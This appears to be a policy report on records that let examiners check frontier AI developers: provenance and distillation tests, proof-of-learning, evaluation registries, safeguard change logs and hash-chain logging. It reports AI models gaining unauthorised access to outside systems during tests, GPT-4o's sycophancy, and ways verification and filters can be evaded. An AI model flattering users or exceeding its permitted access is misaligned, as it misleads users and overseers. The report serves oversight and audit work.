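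Two disputes show how much a developer's own records can add to outside tests. On 1 January 2026, the head of a rival firm claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a 96.8% similarity between certain parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage replied that these parameters are similar in almost any such model. The next day it showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reports. The accuser apologised a day later and conceded that similar layer values alone could hardly settle the matter (Venture Square, *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*).

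*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the other dispute, in which an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored about 0.3 to 0.7, so this result was more informative than the Upstage figure. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

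Researchers have developed better tests, which vary in the access they need. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, only need to send prompts to the suspect model and its alleged parent. They measure how often the two models choose the same next token after short random prompts, then compare the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it derives from that parent. The method works because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged.

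Other tests compare the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates the probability that two models would be as similar as they are if each had started from its own random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a 7-billion-parameter model and compares it with a database of possible parents. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses additional reference models to work out which of two related models is the parent.

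None of these weight tests can detect distillation, because the student shares no weights with its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the student with an earlier checkpoint from its own lineage. For each possible teacher, they calculate

score = L(earlier checkpoint) − L(student),

where L is the average error per token when a model predicts the teacher's answers. A high score means that the student predicts that teacher much better than the earlier checkpoint did. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in catching distillers.

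| Test | Access needed | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Queries to both models | 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of real links | Models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody was trying to evade the test |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Both sets of weights | Found every related pair among 210 pairs | Exact probabilities depend on assumptions about architecture and training |
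| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights and a list of possible parents | Right parent in 13 of 13 cases, no false match in 107 | Rearranging the weights defeats most of the signals |
| *Witness Overlap* | Weights of several related models | Right direction for all 37 links in compressed models, or 93–97% with one reference model | Cannot identify the models that went into a merge |
| Rawat and colleagues, naming a known student's teacher | Earlier checkpoint and the teacher's reasoning | Right for all 19 students made for the study and all 7 real ones | Accuracy fell to zero on the real models when only the teacher's final answers were available |
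| Rawat and colleagues, deciding whether a listed teacher was used | The same, plus known examples to set the threshold | Caught 13 of 19, with no false alarms | 5 false alarms in 19 when the threshold came from other teachers |

These results are good for checking a specific suspicion, but the samples are small. With no false matches in 107 attempts, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 30 false matches in a scan of 1,000 unrelated models.

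Other distillation tests have limits too. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify the individual examples a student learned from, and in one experiment caught 47% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, caught every distilled model in a small preliminary study at a 2% significance level, but their method requires the auditor to train comparison models, which would be extremely expensive at frontier scale. A teacher's owner can also watermark its answers, leaving a statistical pattern that a student may pick up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) finds that rewriting the answers or fine-tuning the student further can weaken this pattern.

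Reconstructing the whole graph from outside is much harder than checking one arrow. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one published merge to within about 0.01 when they knew the possible parents. When they left the true parent off the list in another case, the method gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that no intermediate model is missing, but an examiner may be looking for a missing one. She should therefore start from the developer's graph and use outside tests to check the arrows that matter most. She can check a distillation arrow well only if the developer kept a checkpoint from before the distillation.

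### What a kept checkpoint adds to a hash

A hash only identifies a file, but an examiner who has the checkpoint itself can run the model. She can then repeat an old test or apply one that nobody had thought of when the company released the model.

She can also find out when a behaviour appeared. If the final model deceives its testers and the first checkpoint does not, she tests a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then keeps halving the stretch in which the change happened. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, at most five tests would narrow the change down to a twentieth of the run, and with 1,000, ten tests would narrow it down to a thousandth. This assumes the behaviour stays once it appears, which may not be true.

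Finally, she can re-run part of the training to check that it happened as recorded. She needs a full checkpoint to do this, including the optimiser data (running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight).

| Checkpoint | What it is for | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Every version that the company released or used widely inside | Testing again after an incident | Weights |
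| Every other version whose test results supported a decision | Checking those results | Weights |
| First and last of each training stage | Finding the stage that introduced a behaviour, and testing for distillation | Weights |
| Teachers and the parents of merged models | Tracing an inherited behaviour | Weights |
| Either side of a major change to data or settings, or a worrying test result | Finding the cause | Weights |
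| About ten evenly spaced through pretraining | Narrowing down when a behaviour appeared | Weights |
| A random selection of short segments | Re-running the training | Full checkpoint at the start, weights at the end |

Many of these will be the same file. Apart from the random segments, a typical model might need around 20 copies.

A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). A common training set-up also keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages for it, at four bytes per value. That adds 12 TB, so a full checkpoint is about 14 TB. The table uses a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month.

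| What the company keeps | Volume | Cost per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 14,000 TB | $280,000 | $3.4 million |
| 1,000 copies of the weights | 2,000 TB | $40,000 | $480,000 |
| 20 copies of the weights | 40 TB | $800 | $9,600 |
| 1,000 hashes | Less than 0.1 megabytes | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

For comparison, R-0412 used 50.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $100 million at an assumed $2 each. Keeping 1,000 full checkpoints would add over 3% to that cost each year, while keeping 20 copies of the weights would add about 0.01%. A second copy in another building would double the storage cost, but for the weights that would still be only about 0.02% a year.

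### Checking that the recorded training produced the weights

The graph so far contains only what the developer has declared. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check an arrow by repeating part of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records the settings, which data the model saw at each step, and hashes of that data.
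2. It encrypts these records so that only the verifier can open them, then signs and timestamps them.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The verifier selects some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint and trains for k steps on the recorded data.
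5. It accepts the segment if the distance between its result and the developer's second checkpoint is no more than a tolerance, δ.

In the third step, the verifier follows the arrows in the lineage graph back until it reaches random weights or a model it has already checked. Small error rates add up, so if an honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of five independent honest proofs passes about 95% of the time.

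The tolerance, δ, is necessary because repeating the same training steps rarely gives exactly the same result. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that δ should be larger than this normal variation but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. Researchers soon found ways to produce false records that passed. A cheat could choose convenient starting weights, construct data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or join parts of different runs together. The original method also checks the largest changes in each pass through the data, so a cheat can predict which segments need to be genuine.

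Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with someone who steals a model and wants to claim it without paying for the training. A supervisor has a harder problem because, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to hide it even if that costs more than the original run.

Shavit's proposal centres on a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and the checkpoints. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of these. Later, it loads the real files onto a cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust, where the verifier's programs check them. The developer must generate its starting weights from a short random seed, so it can't present the end of a secret run as the beginning of a declared one. Chips would also save hashes of the weights in their memory at random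 moments, and the developer would have to match each hash to a transcript. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that inspecting about 60 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that passed 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and continued to twice that. Logging hashes on chips depends on secure firmware, and Shavit left the design of a provably reliable transcript check as an open problem.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed part of it. They calculate the random seed from the data itself:

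seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of training data, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single character of the declared dataset, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

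To test the match, they use the fact that models temporarily remember what they have just seen. For a piece of data d, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average error on unseen data − error on d.

The measured value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on data d. If it does not, the developer probably didn't train on d at that point. The verifier needs to sample only about 1% of the data, so the new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute.

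The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and published models with up to 1 billion. These are tiny by current standards, although the effect was stronger in larger models. The tests caught spliced runs, invented checkpoints and missing data. Memorisation can't reveal extra data that the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Re-running the affected segment can reveal it, but the verifier may not pick that segment if the developer added only a little data in a few places. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and nobody knows it in advance. This is a serious gap now that developers use so much reinforcement learning. They could save the generated answers and rewards so that a verifier can at least repeat the updates, but the seed would no longer provide protection.

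### What checking costs, and why results differ between chips

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage problem. After each pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of that pass's checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it. A random draw held after publication decides which segments the verifier will check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. Large language models may train on most of their data only once, so a frontier developer would need to do this at shorter intervals, such as daily.

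If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of segments are false, checking 60 would catch the developer about 95% of the time. If one segment in 1,000 is false, checking 60 would catch it only 6% of the time. For the model with 10¹² parameters, each selected segment would need 16 TB of storage, so storing 60 would cost about $230,000 a year. Re-running them would take 6% of the original compute if the run had 1,000 segments, but only 0.6% if it had 10,000 shorter ones. Shorter segments therefore take less compute to check, but the developer has to save checkpoints more often.

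Shavit observed that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) measured a system in which a secure part of the processor checks random training steps as they happen. With 15% of the steps checked, the overhead reached 30.2% on one small language model. Training entirely inside the secure part would have cost at least six times as much. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to re-run anything, but Choi and colleagues judged them impractically slow in 2023. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, find that which operation takes the most computation depends on the proof system and the length of the input, so faster hardware for one operation may not help much overall.

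Different chips can get different results from the same calculation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and some chips add in a different order. *DiFR* (2025), which studies how models produce answers rather than how they train, reports that special software can make results repeat exactly if the model, program and chip all stay the same. Otherwise, a verifier needs a statistical test. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025), honest output from one Nvidia chip failed a check run on a different type of Nvidia chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes two remedies, switching off the hardware features that cause the variation or rounding intermediate results so that small errors don't build up.

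The developer should therefore record the chip model, the software versions and how it divided the work between chips. Even so, a supervisor may not own a suitable cluster five years later. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a disputed segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces between them are small enough for the verifier to repeat.

These methods aren't ready to be a routine legal test for frontier models. But a law can already require developers to save the seeds, data order and checkpoint hashes, which cost very little to store and which nobody can reliably recreate later. Re-running can wait until a supervisor has a reason to do it.

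### Protecting stored weights from theft

A thief could steal any stored copy of a model, and Shavit warns that people could then copy the weights undetected. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adds that companies may be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to reveal training records that include weights. The security objection is strongest for versions the company would otherwise delete, particularly unreleased models and helpful-only versions. It is much weaker for a model already running on thousands of servers, since one more encrypted copy kept offline adds little risk.

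Encryption protects a stored copy as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. In Jia and colleagues' design, the verifier holds the key. A supervisor that held the keys to every frontier model would be an obvious target, while a developer that held the only key could deliberately lose it to avoid an examination. Split custody avoids both problems. The developer, the supervisor and an independent custodian each hold part of the key, and any two parts can open the file. If one party loses its part or refuses to cooperate, the other two can still give an examiner access. Decryption exposes the weights again, so the examiner should test them on an isolated cluster of the kind Shavit describes.

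Keeping only a hash removes the risk of theft from storage, but nobody can test the model again. This is reasonable for most intermediate checkpoints. For a helpful-only version, the company could keep the hash, the fine-tuning data and the settings, and recreate the model from its parent if an examiner needed it. The new weights probably wouldn't match the old hash exactly, but they should be close enough for most tests. But the law should require companies to keep encrypted copies, under split custody, of released models and the versions behind a release decision.

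## Recording evaluations and changes to safeguards

An examiner with an encrypted copy of an old model can repeat a safety test only if she also knows how staff ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% when the testers add scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task), raise its limits on time and text, and keep the best of five attempts. If the developer had decided that a score below 60% would rule out a dangerous capability, the model would be cleared only under the standard conditions.

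An evaluation record should contain everything a competent outsider needs to repeat the test. The table compares such a record with what developers should publish under the standard.

| Entry | What to record | What *STREAM (ChemBio)* expects in a published report |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Hash, reasoning mode and sampling settings | Version, and whether it is the released one |
| Test version | Hash of the question set, and any changes from the published test | Number of questions, and changes to the recommended method |
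| Prompts | Exact text of everything staff gave the model | A description, with examples if possible |
| Tools | Each tool's version and permissions, the scaffolding code, and network access | A description |
| Attempts | Runs planned and completed, attempts per question, and how staff combined them | Number of runs and sampling method |
| Time and compute | Limits for each attempt, and amounts used | Limits |
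| Safeguards | Each one on or off, with its version | Which were active, and any attempts to bypass them |
| Raw outputs | Every answer and action, with times | One example question and answer |
| Scoring | Answer key, grading instructions, exact grader, and the score for each answer | How graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Failed and abandoned runs | When and why each ended, with partial outputs | No specific entry |
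| Threshold | The score that would change a decision, who set it and when | The score, and whether staff set it beforehand |
| Use of the results | When decision-makers received them, and who disagreed | Time allowed before release, and notable disagreements |

The test version matters because developers often adapt published tests. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed a biology test called ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but an outsider who downloaded the published version would be running a different test.

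A hash of the weights does not fully identify what staff tested, because many models can either answer immediately or reason at length first. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that journals reject papers that omit the exact model version or, where relevant, the reasoning mode. Most researchers could supply these details in about two sentences.

Staff should ideally test with safeguards both on and off, since safeguards can change scores in surprising ways. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. A hidden safeguard can also spoil an outsider's test. Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 at launch to give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The company agreed in June 2026 to make this safeguard visible, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Before then, someone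 measuring the model's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score without knowing why.

If staff keep the raw outputs, an examiner can have them graded again without running the model. This is useful because AI graders tend to favour models from their own family. Raw outputs are also often the only evidence on questions that nobody asked at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, Anthropic searched its old evaluation transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a configuration error. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access when they did.

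A transcript of such a test would repeat the mistaken instruction, while a network log would show the connection, so testers should keep both. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office pressed for information about evidence other than transcripts.

An outsider with a complete record still needs the model, the questions and any private software to repeat the test. Even then, she will rarely get exactly the same score. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two correctly conducted runs will differ by 10 points or more about 18% of the time. California's vetoed replication clause left such differences unresolved. An examiner who has the raw outputs from both runs can compare them question by question to see whether the answers changed or only the grading did.

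### What the reporting standards omit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer can meet it by clearly describing a bad test. It also leaves out randomised trials, in which testers compare people who have AI help with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the difficulties of these trials, such as models that change during the study and participants with very different AI skills. The record of a trial should therefore also show how testers assigned participants to groups and which model version each participant used on each day.

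In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe a record that lists who the evaluators were, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. Of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, only seven specified the evaluators' resources, and three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts.

None of the 20 stated its "obsolescence criteria", the changes to a model or its surroundings that would make the results out of date. Every evaluation record should include these criteria so that staff know which later safeguard changes require a new test. Reporting may have improved since the survey, but both standards are for reports rather than records, so neither requires developers to keep the raw outputs.

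### How one favourable run can mislead

Suppose a company decides to add safeguards if its model scores 50% or more on a 100-question test of a dangerous skill. Staff run the test five times.

| Run | How it ended | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completed | 54 of 100 |
| 2 | Completed | 51 of 100 |
| 3 | Abandoned after a software fault | 35 of 60 |
| 4 | Completed | 55 of 100 |
| 5 | Completed | 46 of 100 |

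They stop after run 5 and keep only that result, 46%, which is below the threshold. Every answer in the file is genuine, but the five runs together give 241 correct answers out of 460, or 52.4%, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. So nobody could say with confidence that the model is below the threshold.

Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. Staff may sincerely believe that something was wrong with the earlier runs, and look less hard for faults in the one they like. If the model has a 52% chance of getting each question right, a single full run will come in below 50% about 31% of the time. The chance that at least one of five full runs does so is

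1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%.

A rule to keep only the final run would not help, because staff can stop as soon as they get a score they like.

Developers should register every evaluation before it starts, and software should block unregistered evaluations as it does unregistered training runs. The entry should give the model's hash, settings, planned number of runs, threshold, and rule for combining results. The testing software then numbers each run, and the entry stays open until staff add a result or a reason for stopping. In the example, the entry might specify five runs, with every answer counted. An examiner who received only run 5 would know that four others existed and could ask for them.

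Testers often need to try out prompts on a few questions and fix faults before the main test. Staff must register these pilot runs too, and label them as pilots beforehand. Otherwise, someone could relabel a disappointing main run as a pilot afterwards. Registration can't improve a weak test, and it won't reveal tests that someone runs on a computer outside the system.

Developers need to keep a separate, dated record of each threshold and how it changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies, but many are verbal descriptions, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training to make weapons, so staff still have to decide what evaluation score would meet them.

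The descriptions can change too. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company says its models may provide significant uplift to threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but an examiner needs to know which wording applied when each test began.

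### Storing hazardous test content

Some test questions would help a person build a weapon, and a capable model's answers may be even more dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of published reports, give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

A developer can divide its own records in a similar way. The general record holds the settings, the subject of each question, the scores, and a hash of every restricted file. An encrypted store, kept off the ordinary network, holds the questions and outputs, with a log of everyone who opens them. A cleared examiner can recompute the hashes to confirm that she has the same files staff used.

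A hash can reveal a short text. Someone who suspects that an answer is one of 1,000 chemicals can hash each name and look for a match. Staff should therefore add a long random number to each file before hashing it, and keep that number in the restricted store.

Restricted storage also helps keep evaluation questions out of training data, where they could raise a later model's score without making it more capable. The Next Web reports that a Claude model reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report at the company's request and noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

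### Two changes that got past review

Developers can also weaken a safeguard without recognizing it as one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew that April. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

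The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

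OpenAI was frank about its mistakes, but it wrote this account afterwards. It did not name the person who decided to launch, reproduce the testers' comments, or give the results of the user trial. A dated approval with the comments and results attached would have recorded all three. A register of evaluations would also have shown, before launch, that nobody had tested for sycophancy.

The Grok case involved a much simpler change. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's code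 review. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The company did not say who had made the change, what the new text was, or how it had got past review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change, but the company's statement did not include the time of the reversal. An automatic log on the servers that deliver the prompt could have recorded the account responsible, the old and new text, the missing approval, and when the change started and ended.

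xAI had already had one warning. In February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which briefly made Grok censor sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

Publishing the prompts did not solve the problem either. In July 2025, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic replies on certain prompt text. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he suggested automating the updates. A log that depends on someone remembering to copy each change will probably miss the unauthorised ones.

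### Which changes need an entry

A safeguard change is any change to a model, its instructions or the software around it that could make harmful behaviour more or less likely, or easier or harder to detect, for any group of users. This definition depends on a change's possible effect rather than its purpose, so it covers OpenAI's product update. It also covers granting exemptions and switching off logs.

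Anthropic overlooked an exemption of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports. A setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the logging of suspicious requests on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them with another model. Staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that were not explained by its own teams' work or deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company nevertheless changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report that month had included a section on changes to its safeguards, but staff can only summarise changes they know about. A daily count of requests served and filtered would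 have shown a gap averaging about 400,000 exchanges a day.

Developers change their systems too often to write a full entry each time. The deployment software should log every change automatically in one line, with the time, the account, and the old and new versions. Staff should add a full entry if a change does any of the following:

- switches off a safeguard or its logging, or exempts anyone from it
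- increases misses, meaning harmful requests that get through, by more than a tenth on a fixed set of test prompts
- gives the public new weights or a new system prompt
- could plausibly affect safety in a way that nobody has measured.

The one-tenth limit is a matter of judgement, but staff should measure the increase from the last version that had a full review. Otherwise, eight changes that each increased misses by 9% would roughly double them without triggering a full entry. If staff decide that a change is too small for a full entry, an examiner can still use the automatic line to question that decision.

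Emergency changes need a faster route. One authorised person should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately, as OpenAI's staff did when they changed the prompt that Sunday night. Loosening one should require two people, even when a faulty filter is blocking a hospital's requests. The software logs the change at once, and staff complete the full entry within three days. An emergency loosening should end automatically after a week unless the usual approver confirms it, because staff will otherwise use the emergency route to avoid review.

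### A worked entry

In this invented example, a misuse filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score above a threshold. The service receives 10 million benign requests a day, and users have complained that the filter blocks too many of them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | S-0207 |
| What changed | Blocking threshold of filter F-12 raised from 0.6 to 0.8 for all users; model unchanged |
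| Why | Complaints from nurses and chemistry teachers |
| Benign requests blocked | 40,000 a day before, 10,000 after; estimated by applying both thresholds to the same week's traffic |
| Harmful test prompts missed | 100 of 2,000 before, 240 after; test set T-31, with its hash |
| Requested by | Head of product, 7 September |
| Approved by | Head of safeguards, 9 September |
| Who could have refused | Head of safeguards; chief security officer |
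| Objections | Biosecurity lead asked for 0.7; overruled because complaints would continue |
| Date live | 10 September, 14:00 to 16:00 |
| How to reverse it | On-call engineer restores 0.6, in about ten minutes; last tested 1 September |
| Next review | 10 October, or sooner if misuse reports rise |

Staff must record the approval and any objections before the change goes live. *Who Can Say No?* warns that an objection logged afterwards shows only that someone disagreed, not that the objection could have changed anything. The paper also recommends that the objection come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead, and that only the supervisor see that person's name. The entry includes the date of the last reversal test because an untested procedure may not work.

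The filter now blocks 0.1% of benign requests, down from 0.4%, so 30,000 more get through each day. It misses 12% of the harmful test prompts, up from 5%. An examiner could conclude that the filter has become considerably worse at catching such prompts. If staff drew the 2,000 prompts at random from a larger collection, the miss rate for that collection probably rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, so chance does not explain the result.

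She could not conclude that 140 more harmful requests get through each day, because the 2,000 prompts are a fixed test, not a day's traffic. Daily misses would rise from 50 to 120 if users sent 1,000 similar harmful requests a day, and from 5,000 to 12,000 if they sent 100,000.

She could estimate the real number from a sample of blocked requests. Suppose reviewers find that the filter was blocking 9,500 harmful requests a day before the change. If it caught 95% of harmful requests, about 10,000 were arriving each day, and misses have risen from 500 to 1,200 a day. The estimate assumes that real attackers write much like the people who wrote the test.

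A miss may not lead to harm, because the model may still refuse the request. But an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting past the filter at least once before the change, and a 72% chance after it.

The entry also leaves out two things she should ask for. One is a breakdown of the 140 new misses by subject, since most could be questions about household poisons or about biological weapons. The other is the result at 0.7, the threshold the biosecurity lead wanted. If that setting would have cut blocked benign requests to 15,000 a day with only 130 misses, the approver's decision would be hard to defend.

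Anthropic made a comparable change in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

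That figure covers all biology requests, so it does not show how many of the newly allowed ones were benign. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate before or after the change. It may have measured these rates and chosen not to publish them. An overall miss rate would probably not help an attacker much, and an examiner would need it to judge whether the change was reasonable.

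## Making records tamper-evident and finding what is missing

An examiner can use safeguard entry S-0207 only if she can rely on it. Such a record could be altered, missing or false from the start. It would be altered if someone changed the number of missed prompts from 240 to 140 after an incident in November. It would be missing if staff had raised the filter's threshold in September without writing an entry. It would be false from the start if they had typed 140 in September, knowing that the true number was 240.

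Most cryptographic techniques detect only alteration. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, accept that a malicious user can put garbage into a log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change an entry afterwards without being detected. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* similarly separates checking that an operator runs its log correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do only some of these checks and assume they have done them all.

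| Technique | What it does | Altered later | Never made | False when made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Sums up all entries in one short code | Yes, if an outsider holds the code | No | No |
| Outside timestamp | Shows that a file existed by a certain time | Yes | No | Only a false early date |
| Outside witness | Checks that the log only grows | Yes | No | No |
| Unalterable storage | Blocks changes and deletions | Prevents it | No | No |
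| Audit trail | Keeps the original and every change | Yes, if nobody can edit the trail | No | No |
| Numbered entries | Shows breaks in the sequence | Deletions only | Only if the event got a number | No |
| Matching with independent sources | Compares two accounts of one event | Often | Yes | Often |
| Unannounced retrieval test | Shows whether staff can produce a record | If the examiner checks its hash | Yes, for the records she requests | No |

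Random sampling is not in the table because it is a way of choosing which records to check, and what it detects depends on the check used.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach write this as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function, Cᵢ is the chain value after that entry, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

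A much simpler rule in place of H lets readers follow this by hand. The rule multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The entries below are the numbers of harmful prompts that a filter missed in four tests, and the chain starts from 0.

| Test | Prompts missed | Chain value | Chain value if someone changes test 2 to 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
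| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 240 | 349 | 249 |
| 3 | 236 | 88 | 976 |
| 4 | 251 | 985 | 597 |

If the forger changes only the entry, the examiner recalculates the chain, gets 249 where the log has 349, and finds the alteration. A more careful forger also replaces every later chain value, so recalculating the chain reveals nothing. But this changes the final value from 985 to 597, so an examiner who wrote down 985 before the change knows that someone has altered the log.

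A chain that only the developer holds is weak evidence because the developer could alter entries and rebuild it. An ordinary computer could rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds. The developer could also delete the last hundred entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. An outsider who holds the final value and the number of entries can detect both the rebuilding and the deletion.

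Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, whereas anyone could do it for the rule in the example.

### Merkle trees

An examiner who wants to check one old entry in a chain has to work through everything that came after it. Crosby and Wallach calculated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based design needed about 3 kilobytes.

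A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, called the root. For four entries, with h₁ to h₄ as the hashes of the entries themselves:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Suppose the examiner already holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The developer gives her the entry and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. She then does the following:

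1. She hashes entry 3 to get h₃.
2. She combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. She combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the result with her root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the developer issued the root. She can confirm this without seeing any of the other entries, which is useful if they contain hazardous test results or trade secrets.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A proof for a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A proof for a chain of the same length would need about half a million hashes on average, or 17 megabytes.

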